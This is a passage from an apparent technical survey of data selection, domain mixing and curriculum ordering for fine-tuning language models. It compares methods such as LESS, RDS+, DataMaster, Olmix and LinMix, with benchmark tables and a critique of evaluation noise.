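LESS and RDS+ differ in both representation and selection rule, so comparing them directly can't establish which difference matters. Nayak and colleagues varied the two separately. For the representation, they compared LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and embeddings from a small sentence model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs on 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, with three random seeds. The targets were BBH, HumanEval, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, with between 8 (GSM8K) and 81 (BBH) target examples each.

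They first tested whether distance from the target examples predicts results after training. For each representation, they sorted the pool into ten bands by this distance and trained on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance on every task. With hidden states or embeddings, distance predicted the loss poorly, and the farthest band sometimes had the lowest loss. LESS distance also predicted benchmark scores on four of the five tasks.

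In the budget experiment, which used turn-taking throughout, LESS had the lowest loss on every task and the best benchmark scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ scored best on GSM8K at every budget. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also found that similarity searches did especially well on GSM8K, and suggests that the pool contains near-identical problems, which such searches retrieve directly. On HumanEval, random selection did about as well as the best method at larger budgets.

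The gains over random selection shrank as the budget grew, and random subsets often matched or beat the published methods. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the possible advantage, one part of which shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples selected and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. The theorem only weakly supports what they observed, because with $d = 8{,}192$, going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks that part by less than 0.04%. It can explain the result only if the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, as the researchers suggest. A simpler explanation is that a pool has a limited number of close matches, so a larger budget forces any method to accept weaker ones. When the budget equals the whole pool, every method selects the same examples.

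When every selection rule used LESS gradients, turn-taking did best at small budgets, while the highest-score rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks. At larger budgets, the best rules used optimal transport. These rules give each target example equal weight, spread that weight over nearby candidates, and keep the candidates that receive the most. They therefore favor candidates close to many target examples over those close to a single unusual one.

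Most of this ranking disappeared with a different pool. With 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the Olmo 3 project's newer instruction data, selecting by hidden states or embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K, and no method won consistently. LESS still predicted the loss well. On MMLU-Pro, the base Qwen3 4B model beat the versions fine-tuned on selected data. The best method in a published comparison may not win on another pool, so the original model and one trained on a random sample belong in every test.

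### Lower loss without a better score

In the band closest to the target, selecting examples by sentence embeddings gave better benchmark scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite much higher loss. Xia and colleagues list this mismatch between loss and benchmark scores among the limitations of LESS.

This is partly because the loss averages over tokens, while a benchmark usually checks only the final answer. For example, if a model gives every correct token in a 50-token solution to a word problem a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.105, and it will write the whole solution correctly if it always picks the most probable token. Another model gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 but gives the number that determines the answer a probability of 0.05. Its average loss is lower, at 0.070, but it will probably get the answer wrong.

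The loss in these experiments also favors LESS, because Nayak and colleagues computed it on the same target examples that guided the selection. For GSM8K, there were only eight. LESS selects data to lower the loss on those examples, so it should do well on this measure whether or not the model gets better at the other 1,319 problems.

Example length may also matter. LESS chose shorter examples than hidden states and embeddings did on every task, and Nayak and colleagues suspect this explains why those two catch up at larger budgets. A short example can closely match the target's style but teach little reasoning.

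Finally, training on the selected data can disrupt the format of a model's answers. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Llama 3.1 8B scored below 9% on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions, after training on data that LESS had chosen for that test. Guessing would score about 20%, so the model was probably not giving answers that the grader could read. A low loss on a few target examples wouldn't reveal this problem.

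### The cost of gradients

Computing the gradients for 270,000 candidates took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The developer only has to do this once, because the compressed gradients (17.7 GB) can be stored and used to score the pool against a new target in under a minute. At the same rate, a pool of 5.8 million would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, so the RDS+ researchers left LESS out of their large-pool experiment.

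They estimate that a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a training step on the same text, so the three gradient passes they would have needed for LESS would take nine times as much as scoring the pool with RDS+. Scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ still takes about as much computation as training for two epochs on nearly a million, if the examples have similar lengths. When the researchers counted this computation, RDS+ did better than random selection only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more. A developer who wants 10,000 examples for one model could use the same computation to train on a much larger random sample.

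A smaller model can do the scoring with less compute. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS gradients with SmolLM and SmolLM2, two models of 135 million weights each, and used them to choose data for Llama 2 7B. The chosen data matched or beat random selection on all five tasks and sometimes beat data chosen with Llama's own gradients. Pythia 160M, which is about the same size, did no better than random on several tasks. Xia and colleagues had similar trouble using Pythia models to select data for Llama, so a small selector is worth testing on one target before a developer relies on it.

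### Agents that choose from a written request

A developer may not have target examples at all. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, built DataMaster, which starts from a plain request such as "Select medical question answering data". Four agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, narrow the pool in turn:

- The domain agent groups a mixed pool into clusters, labels them and keeps those that fit the request.
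- The characteristic agent inspects the data and writes filtering rules, such as length limits or banned keywords.
- The informativeness agent sets weights for four measures of how much the model being trained could learn from an example, including its loss and its uncertainty.
- The quality agent writes a scoring guide for the task, grades the remaining examples and keeps the best.

Each agent adapts its criteria to the request. For example, the system may favor moderately difficult examples for mathematics and examples with rare facts for medicine.

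Zhou and colleagues tested DataMaster with three models and six pools, two each for mathematics, medicine and code. For each of the 18 pairings of model and pool, they trained the model on 10,000 examples chosen by DataMaster. These models scored 3.5 to 9.9 points higher than models trained on randomly selected examples in all 18 pairings, and beat models trained on the full pool in 12. DataMaster's worst result against the full pool was with Llama 3.1 8B on a medical pool of 410,000 examples, where it scored 64.97 and the full pool 67.27, a small loss given that it used one forty-first of the data.

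The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same task. DataMaster scored higher in 14 of 18 settings, but Claude Code also usually beat the fixed scoring methods. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting a capable model look at the data and adapt, with less coming from the particular four stages. The researchers note that their prompt told Claude Code to limit its costs, so it could probably have done better.

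DataMaster's model calls cost about $4 to $5 per selection, which is cheap compared with 48 GPU-hours of computing gradients. But Zhou and colleagues don't report the models' scores before fine-tuning. This matters most for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which was already post-trained and may have got worse with every dataset. They also didn't compare DataMaster with LESS or RDS+, although it beat three other methods that use target examples. A developer who has good target examples therefore can't yet tell whether a written request would work better than those examples.

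## Setting the share of each kind of data

After choosing good examples within each domain, developers must still decide how many to take from each. Dong and colleagues found that the amount of data from a domain matters more than its share of the mix, but when the total amount of data is fixed, the share determines the amount. They choose shares by trial and error, by measuring how much each domain helps on its own, or by fitting a formula to the results of many small training runs.

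### Changing the mix by hand

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Llama 3.1. The team first trained the model on its previous mix and listed the skills on which it lagged behind the best models. For each skill, the team gathered data and chose the mix that scored best on that skill, ignoring all other scores. The resulting single-skill models showed roughly how high each score could go. The team then combined the mixes, trained on the result and repeated the cycle, adding data for weak skills, removing poorer datasets and cutting down very large ones.

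During this loop, the team removed training prompts that overlapped with test questions, which lowered scores slightly. They searched for prompts that shared runs of eight tokens with test questions, and counted a question as overlapping when such runs covered more than half of it. The cleaning removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and produced two of the five intermediate mixes. Accepting the lower scores was sensible, since leaked test questions would have distorted every later comparison.

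The final mix had about 940,000 examples. The team then removed one kind of data at a time and retrained the 8B model:

| Data removed | Average of 12 tests | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Real user chats | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Persona prompts | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 93.9 |
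| Mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 93.5 |

GPT-4o generated the persona prompts from descriptions of different people, to teach mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. Removing them cut IFEval by 19.2 points, which alone lowers the 12-test average by 1.6 points and accounts for its whole drop. Removing safety or mathematics data also mostly lowered scores on the tests that the data targeted. A developer can therefore adjust these domains one at a time without affecting the others much, at least at this size. The experiment is less useful for setting shares, because removing a domain entirely doesn't show whether half as much of it would have done as well.

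Random variation is also a problem when tuning a mix this way. Five 8B runs with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the table are probably real. Three 70B runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a spread larger than any of those drops.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues built their mixing experiments around a base mix of 100,000 examples, drawn from an update of the Olmo 2 mix, which gave each comparison the same background. Their main documented decision was to start SFT from the Olmo 3 reasoning model instead of the base model, which they found improved the result significantly. The model had therefore already trained on the reasoning model's SFT data, over a third of which was mathematics, so the shares of the Instruct mix alone understate how much mathematics it trained on.

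*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter version of the loop for midtraining. Each small test run takes half its data from the previous stable mix and half from the new source, which exposes sources that damage other abilities. The team also traced sudden jumps in the loss to bad batches of data. However, this test would reject a source that helps at a 5% share but hurts at 50%.

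Shares set by hand differed widely between two recent models. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, reports in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that about 75% of its SFT tokens came from agent sessions in code repositories, 3% from agentic mathematics, and 22% from other data included to limit forgetting. Elsewhere, the report gives the agentic total as about 85%. Sessions with reasoning make up 45% of the tokens and sessions without it 30%, although the two groups have the same number of samples. For the model with 2.5 billion weights in *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated their main set of agent sessions 14 times, but agentic data still made up only about 16% of the 8.8 million examples in the second SFT stage.

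Zhao and colleagues also compared training on long reasoning data and agentic data separately and together. Long reasoning data alone gave 90.8 on MATH-500 and 0.0 on SWE-bench Verified, agentic data alone gave 30.0 and 25.4, and the two together gave 91.2 and 27.0. Adding agentic data therefore gave the model a new ability without lowering its MATH-500 score, though its LiveCodeBench score fell from 31.4 with reasoning data alone to 29.3 with both.

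### Shares from measured gains

*NebulaExp-8B*, a paper from ZTE, set the share of each kind of data partly by a rule. It sorted its data into three domains: mathematics, code and "other", which was general text with no dedicated mathematics or code. After selecting examples within each domain, it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each one separately. It then divided 150,000 examples among the domains according to how far each single-domain model beat Qwen's own post-trained 8B model, averaged over 11 benchmarks. This gave 44,000 mathematics, 17,000 code and 89,000 other examples.

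| Training data | Average of 11 | IFEval | AIME 2024 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own 8B model | 55.01 | 82.62 | 29.17 | 25.60 | 23.65 |
| 100,000 mathematics | 56.64 | 76.52 | 42.50 | 26.30 | 20.36 |
| 100,000 code | 54.87 | 79.11 | 33.33 | 22.80 | 23.35 |
| 150,000 other | 59.31 | 75.79 | 31.67 | 63.90 | 22.75 |
| 150,000 mixed | 60.99 | 77.08 | 44.17 | 61.50 | 23.65 |

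The model trained on the mix kept most of the strengths of the models trained on single domains. It matched the mathematics model on AIME with fewer than half as many mathematics examples, and nearly matched the "other" model on ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles.

The shares aren't proportional to the gains, however. The gains over Qwen's model were 4.30 points for "other" data, 1.63 for mathematics and −0.14 for code. Dividing 150,000 examples in proportion to those gains, with none for code, would give 109,000 "other" and 41,000 mathematics examples. The "other" run also had 50% more data than the rest, and correcting for that gives about 96,000 "other" and 54,000 mathematics examples, still with no code.

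Something must have raised the share for code. The ZTE team smoothed negative contributions when it divided a domain's budget among its example scores, and it may have done the same here. Adding 1.14 points to every gain before dividing gives 45,000 mathematics, 16,000 code and 89,000 other examples, very close to the actual split. This explanation is a guess, since one adjustable constant can fit two free numbers fairly well by luck.

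The guess exposes a weakness in the rule, which is that the shares depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Measuring from a weaker baseline adds the same constant to every gain. The ZTE team measured from Qwen's own model, which has been through a full post-training process, so a gain of −0.14 means that 100,000 code examples did about as well on average as that process. If the team had measured from a model that scored 30, the gains would have been 26.6, 24.9 and 29.3, and each domain would have received about a third of the data.

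The rule also uses the wrong kind of gain, the average effect of the first 100,000 examples in each domain. A developer dividing a budget needs to know what the next thousand would add, and the average is a poor guide to that when an ability levels off early, as chat does. In the ZTE team's experiment, the rule beat two alternatives, one that set shares by the number of distinct topic clusters in each domain and one that removed near-duplicates before mixing. The team did not compare the rule with an even split, so the experiment is better evidence for mixing than for these particular shares.

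Instruction following got worse, with IFEval falling from 82.62 to 77.08. All three single-domain models also scored below Qwen's model on this test, so a different split of the same pools would probably not have fixed it. Adding dedicated instruction-following examples brought the score back to 82.26. The ZTE team still chose the version without them as its main SFT model because that version had the highest average across 11 tests. The drop on IFEval lowers that average by only half a point.

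### Fitting a predictor to many small runs

A developer with a dozen domains can't test every combination, but can test some and predict the rest. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version that they built for pretraining Olmo 3. It has three steps:

1. Train many small *proxy models*, each on a different random mix of the domains, and test them all.
2. Fit a formula that predicts test results from the shares.
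3. Find the shares with the best predicted result, and train the full-size model on them.

For each test $i$, the formula is

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

where $p$ is the list of shares and $\hat f_i$ is the predicted error, measured as the loss on the correct answer per byte of text. The fitted numbers are $c_i$, an error floor, and $A_i$, which has one entry per domain. Suppose the entry for mathematics is −1 and the other entries are 0. Raising the mathematics share from 20% to 40% then lowers the predicted error by 0.15, and raising it from 40% to 60% lowers it by 0.12, so returns diminish.

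Averaged over $n$ tests, the best shares minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The second term penalizes moving away from $p_0$, the natural proportions of the data. This helps because the predictor is imperfect, and the shares with the best predictions gave worse full-size models than shares slightly closer to $p_0$. The constraint limits training to at most $k$ passes over any domain, where $N_j$ is the domain's size and $R$ is the length of the run. Without it, a mix with 40% code, drawn from data that is 5% code, could repeat the code eight times.

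Chen and colleagues found that $3(m+1)$ proxy runs are enough for $m$ domains, or 75 runs for 24 domains. Proxies with 30 million weights ranked mixes in nearly the same order as models with a billion (a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for proxies with 1 million). In their largest test, with 64 domains, a model trained on the best mix took a third of the training steps to reach the final score of one trained on the natural proportions.

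*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) changes which mixes the proxies train on. Random mixes tend to resemble the natural proportions, so they provide little information about any one domain. LinMix instead gives almost every domain either its maximum share or nothing. It puts the domains in random order and fills each to its maximum until the shares add up to 100%, then does the same in reverse order.

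Suppose the caps are 50% for mathematics, 40% for code, and 30% each for chat and science. Filling the domains in the order chat, mathematics, code, science gives 30% chat, 50% mathematics, 20% code and no science. The reverse order gives 30% science, 40% code, 30% mathematics and no chat. After many such runs, a plain linear fit gives each domain a single value, and the final mix fills the domains up to their caps, starting with the most valuable, until the shares total 100%. If mathematics has the highest value, followed by code, science and chat, the mix is 50% mathematics, 40% code and 10% science.

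With 24 domains, LinMix roughly matched or beat the older methods. With 288 domains, no formula fitted the older random mixes well (the rank correlation was 0.39 at most). There, LinMix raised benchmark accuracy by 11% on average over the best nonlinear alternative.

### Whether predictors carry over to fine-tuning

Both papers tested only pretraining. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), an optimal mix estimated from small proxy models has to transfer to mixes the proxies weren't trained on and to the full-size model. Fine-tuning makes both transfers harder.

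A small proxy model can be used to choose a mix for a large model only if both rank the mixes in the same order. Ren and colleagues' long-reasoning data helped a 14B model on GPQA but hurt a 1.7B model, so testing on the 1.7B model would have led to the wrong choice of data for the 14B model. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also finds that larger models need a larger share of knowledge data and smaller shares of mathematics and code.

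The proxies' scores must also take little compute to measure and have little noise. Olmix achieves this with a loss-based measure, but in fine-tuning, loss often ranks models differently than benchmarks do. Fitting benchmark scores instead adds noise, which takes more runs or more test questions to average out.

The formula's shape must also match how performance changes with the amount of data. LinMix's basic linear fit assumes that a domain's tenth percentage point adds as much as its first. A straight line would fit chat and safety data badly, because chat gains most from its first thousand examples and too much safety data causes over-refusal. Baniecki and colleagues offer a curved version in which each extra sequence adds less than the last. This would suit chat better but still couldn't describe an effect that reverses, as it can with safety data.

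Finally, the limit on repetition would need to be higher. Olmix allows at most four passes over any domain, while Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results on long reasoning after eight or more.

There are two tests in fine-tuning, though neither uses Olmix or LinMix. In one, the ZTE team fitted a regression for its reasoning model over mathematics, code and science. It used Qwen3-8B itself as the proxy and shortened the runs, which avoided the problem of model size. It first gave the model basic reasoning training so that the runs would measure the effect of the mix rather than the first steps of learning to reason. The regression's errors shrank as results came in, and the search ended with 60% mathematics, 20% code and 20% science, which gave the highest average gain of the mixes tried.

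An early model trained only on mathematics scored 14.83 on LiveCodeBench because it often formatted its code in a way the grader couldn't read. The low score initially discouraged the team from raising the mathematics share. Adding some code data largely fixed the formatting, and the benefit of mathematics then became clear. With only three domains, a developer could probably have found a similar mix by hand.

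In *FastMix*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the larger test, with eight domains. They searched for a mix with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then used that mix to fine-tune a 7B mathematics model. RegMix, which fits a regression to random mixes, and CLIMB, which narrows the search in rounds, each had 64 proxy runs and took about 116 GPU-hours. CLIMB's mix averaged 59.9 over four tests of mathematics, code and science.

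Tan and colleagues' own method averaged 65.4 after 2.2 GPU-hours. It trains one proxy and adjusts the shares as it goes. Each share $\alpha_i$ acts as a weight on the loss of domain $i$, so the effect of changing it is a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$$

Here $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, $g_i$ is the gradient on domain $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the dot-product rule for transfer, and it raises the share of any domain whose updates also lower the validation loss.

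This is weak evidence against predictors, since both rivals ran on a reduced budget. RegMix normally uses 512 proxies, and the kind of regression it fits needed more than 118 runs in Chen and colleagues' tests with 24 domains. The test does suggest that proxy runs take a lot of compute in fine-tuning, where a proxy must already be a competent model. Tan and colleagues found in their industrial work that proxies with fewer than half a billion weights gave very noisy shares, even with RegMix. They also found that capping each source's growth, for example at three times its original size, worked better than a penalty like Olmix's.

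### The average that decides the winner

Every method described so far ranks mixes by an average score, and the choice of average can change the ranking. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two large open mixes, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, with the same settings. SmolTalk has about 1.04 million examples and was designed for small chat models. By the researchers' labels, Tulu 3 is 36% mathematics and 15% code, and 95% of its examples are single exchanges. SmolTalk is 23% mathematics and 13% code, has much more editing and creative writing, and 70% of its examples are longer conversations.

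SmolTalk won on the average of 14 benchmarks, 12 from two public leaderboards and two versions of HumanEval. Tulu won on both versions of HumanEval. Grouping the same scores differently changes the result:

| What counts equally | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 14 benchmarks | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| Leaderboard 1, leaderboard 2, code | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| Leaderboard 1, leaderboard 2, each HumanEval version | 51.0 | 50.6 |

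Djuhera and colleagues then had Llama 3.3 70B label every example in both sets by task, difficulty and quality, and combined high-quality examples from a wide range of tasks into a new mix, TuluTalk. It is 14% smaller than Tulu and 23% smaller than SmolTalk, and matched or beat both on key benchmarks. The recipe changed both the quality of the examples and the share of each kind, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. But the result does show that two mixes with different strengths can be a better source of examples than either one alone.

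The Tulu 3 comparisons also depend on a single test. Tulu 3's 8B model averaged 60.1 over 12 tests, while RLHFlow SFT V2, another open model of the same size, averaged 56.0. But the RLHFlow model scored higher on seven of the tests and tied on one. On the safety test, it scored 43.5 to Tulu's 93.1, and without that test both models average about 57. A developer with another way to handle harmful requests might reasonably prefer the RLHFlow mix.

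In the ZTE experiment, the choice of tests also changes the recommended shares. ZebraLogic supplied more than half of the mix's gain over Qwen's model, and the ZTE team warns that some of the "other" examples may resemble its puzzles. These are the gains with and without that test:

| Training data | Gain, all 11 tests | Gain, without ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.63 | +1.72 |
| Code | −0.14 | +0.12 |
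| Other | +4.30 | +0.90 |
| Mix | +5.98 | +2.98 |

The mix still ranks first, but mathematics now leads other data by almost two to one. Dividing the examples in proportion would then give about 94,000 mathematics, 6,000 code and 49,000 other examples, nearly reversing the original balance between mathematics and other data.

Some developers openly choose how much weight to give each ability. For pretraining, Poolside fitted a predictor to about 60 proxy runs and chose a weight for each group of abilities, with an emphasis on coding. In a trial, a 3B model trained on the resulting mix scored 43% higher on HumanEval+ than one trained on the hand-made mix, and 39% higher on LiveCodeBench, which Poolside hadn't used in the search. It scored between 0.9% and 6.8% lower on four commonsense tests, which Poolside considered unsurprising given its goals.

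Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on their 20 pretraining benchmarks within each of six categories, then averaged the six results, so that four knowledge tests counted no more than two mathematics tests. They also fitted a separate model to predict how well each pretraining checkpoint would use tools after post-training. Code scores had 37.7% of the weight in that model, compared with one sixth in the average used to rank data mixes. For a model meant to use tools, an equal average across categories may undervalue mixes that are strong in code.

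## Ordering examples from easy to hard

After choosing the examples and their proportions, a developer can still choose the order in which the model sees them. A *curriculum* is a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They started from the observation that people and animals learn better when examples come in a meaningful order rather than a random one, and hypothesised that a curriculum makes a neural network learn faster and can also lead it to a better final solution.

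Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, compared thousands of orderings on standard benchmark datasets. Random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard order, but easy-to-hard helped when training time was short or the data were noisy. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so these results left open whether easy-to-hard order helps when fine-tuning language models.

### Ways to measure difficulty

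A curriculum needs a difficulty score for every example. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, compared ten scores for mathematics problems, in five groups:

- **Problem difficulty:** the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the notation, how hard the text is to understand, and the *pass rate*, which is the fraction of its attempts that the model gets right.
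- **Surprisal:** how improbable the model finds the tokens of its own answers.
- **Confidence margin:** the gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest next tokens. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the gap is 2.9. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, it is 0.7.
- **Uncertainty:** the entropy of the likeliest next tokens, which is high when several are about equally probable.
- **Variability:** $\hat p(1 - \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the pass rate.

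These scores can rank the same problems differently. A long but routine sum has many steps but few surprises. Variability is 0 both for problems the model always solves and for problems it never solves, so sorting by it doesn't give an easy-to-hard order.

### Easy first, hard first and random order

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with LoRA on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, once in ascending order of each score, once in descending order and once shuffled. Each test had 512 problems. These are the results for two of the ten scores:

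| Order | Gemma 3 4B: GSM8K | MATH | Mistral 7B: GSM8K | MATH | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.52 | 21.68 | 60.35 | 18.75 | 62.50 | 18.55 |
| Fewest steps first | 54.30 | 25.78 | 59.77 | 16.41 | 60.35 | 21.88 |
| Most steps first | 56.05 | 19.53 | 65.62 | 17.58 | 70.90 | 20.31 |
| Least surprising first | 56.84 | 24.41 | 57.81 | 17.38 | 65.43 | 20.90 |
| Most surprising first | 52.15 | 24.02 | 63.09 | 17.19 | 60.16 | 18.36 |

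No order was best in every case. Starting with the problems that need the most steps gave the best GSM8K score for Mistral and Llama, but on MATH, starting with those that need the fewest was better for Gemma and Llama. The paper's introduction associates hard-to-easy order with harder tasks, but its discussion of problem difficulty associates it with simpler ones. The "reverse" order for confidence margin is also confusingly named, because it puts the most confident examples first, which most people would call easy-to-hard.

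Jia and colleagues conclude that order alone can substantially change the result, but they appear to have trained only one shuffled model of each kind. For Mistral, 18 of the 20 planned orders beat the shuffled run on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, but none beat it on MATH. For eight of the ten scores, sorting in either direction beat the shuffled run on ASDiv. The single shuffled run may have happened to do badly on ASDiv and well on MATH, or sorting in either direction may help with simple problems and hurt with hard ones. A few more shuffled runs would show which explanation is right.

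Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard order beat random order, hard-to-easy did worst, and a schedule that adapted during training did best. *mR3* (2025) tried several orders for training models that grade responses and adopted easy-to-hard after it scored best on validation data. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order matched the curriculum's best score at three of five stages but was less stable, and after one epoch all fifteen outputs from the model trained in random order failed.

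ZTE's *NebulaExp-8B* trained a model on 75,000 short reasoning examples and then on 75,000 long ones. The model averaged 44.98 over six benchmarks, against 44.64 when it trained on all 150,000 at once. Training on only the long examples gave 46.6, so leaving out the short examples raised the average more than ordering them did, although the short-to-long model scored higher on AIME.

### Transfer between difficulty levels

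Ding and Ye tried to explain when a curriculum works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic word problems (iGSM) and programming problems (KodCode). They sorted the puzzles into levels by the number of blank cells, the word problems by reasoning steps and the programming problems by GPT's pass rate. Every schedule used the same amount of data:

| Schedule | Sudoku | iGSM | KodCode |
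|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.164 | 0.353 | 0.607 |
| Easy to hard | 0.205 | 0.350 | 0.580 |
| Easy to hard, with half of each stage random | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.582 |

Each schedule performed best on one task. Ding and Ye explain this with their *relative transfer* ratio, $\text{Re}(i,j)$, which is the dot product of the gradients of levels $i$ and $j$ divided by the squared length of level $i$'s gradient.

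Suppose the loss on easy puzzles has gradient $(1, 1)$ and the loss on hard puzzles has gradient $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is 4, so the relative transfer from hard to easy is $4/2 = 2$, meaning a step on hard puzzles lowers the easy loss twice as much as a step on easy puzzles would. Transfer from easy to hard is only $4/10 = 0.4$. If the hard gradient were $(1, -0.8)$, transfer from hard to easy would be $0.2/2 = 0.1$, and a step on hard puzzles would lower the easy loss only a tenth as much as a step on easy puzzles.

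The team measured these ratios in the last stage of the curriculum, when the model trains only on the hardest level. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles transferred strongly to all the easier levels. On iGSM and KodCode, transfer was much weaker, so the model needed more practice on the easier levels to keep its performance there.

This explains why an easy-to-hard order does no harm on Sudoku, but not why it beats random order. If training on the hardest puzzles improves performance on easier ones so much, training on hard puzzles from the start might have worked just as well. Ding and Ye didn't run that comparison. The ratio also grows with the size of the hard level's gradient, so a steep loss on hard examples can look like strong transfer.

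### A sampling rule built on transfer

Ding and Ye then replaced the fixed schedule with one that adjusts itself. Every 25 steps, it estimates the gradients from 8 examples per level and sets each level's share of the next batches. If $k$ is the current level, the rule has four steps:

1. Find the levels that the current one helps too little, meaning those with $\text{Re}(i,k) < 0.5$.
2. Average their ratios to get $\bar R$, and give the current level the share $\rho_k = 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar R - \beta)})$. Stronger transfer means a larger share.
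3. Divide the remaining $1 - \rho_k$ among the levels from step 1 in proportion to $e^{-\lambda \text{Re}(i,k)}$, so that the levels with the least transfer get the most practice.
4. If a harder level $j$ helps the current one a great deal, with $\text{Re}(k,j) > 0.85$, move some of the current level's share to it.

Suppose the model is on level 4, and its transfer to levels 1, 2 and 3 is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Level 3 needs no extra practice, and the average transfer to the other two is 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, level 4 gets 55% of the examples, level 1 gets 25% and level 2 gets 20%.

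Those settings are only for illustration, since the paper gives the two thresholds but not $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$. The choice of settings matters a good deal. With the values above, every ratio in the average is below 0.5, so the current level's share could never exceed 62% in step 2.

The adaptive schedule scored 0.231 on Sudoku, 0.428 on iGSM and 0.619 on KodCode, which is 2.6, 3.8 and 1.2 points above the best fixed schedule for each task. It moved quickly to hard puzzles on Sudoku and kept many easier problems in the mix on KodCode. Removing step 4 lowered the Sudoku score to 0.213. Dividing the remaining share evenly in step 3 lowered the iGSM score to 0.390, the same as the best fixed schedule's.

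### Noise, small models and short answers

With 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a gain of 2.6 points is weak evidence. The other two tests have 200 problems each, so the standard error is about 5 points, larger than either gain. Some scores, such as 0.428, aren't multiples of 1/200, so they may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. The thresholds are also a concern because the team reports results for several values on the same benchmarks. Changing the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the KodCode score to 0.603, slightly below the score for random order.

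Changing only the shuffle can also reverse a close result. Adam averages recent gradients, so each example's effect is spread over many steps and depends on its position. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on two mixes of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. Depending on the learning rate, comparing one run of each mix would have reversed the sign of the average difference 16.5% to 43.7% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ when shuffling causes a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each side needs about

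$$n \ge 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. If scores varied by 2 points between shuffles, confirming a 2.6-point gain would take 10 runs of each schedule.

In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw an order effect disappear when they repeated the experiment. Across six pairs of mathematics skills, the largest difference between training orders was 0.062 in summed accuracy. Two reruns gave 0.010 and −0.015. The sign of the order effect also changed three times within a single run, so a study that tests only the final model may get a different result if the run is longer or shorter. Ding and Ye likewise saw the best fixed schedule on iGSM change during training.

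The main evidence for the adaptive schedule is its consistency. It also beat the best fixed schedule on Sudoku and iGSM with three larger models, and on two tasks where a model trained on its own answers, for a total of 11 wins in 11 comparisons. If it were no better than the three alternatives, it would come first only about a quarter of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.9 points, except for a 20-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B on iGSM, which could come from a poor baseline run.

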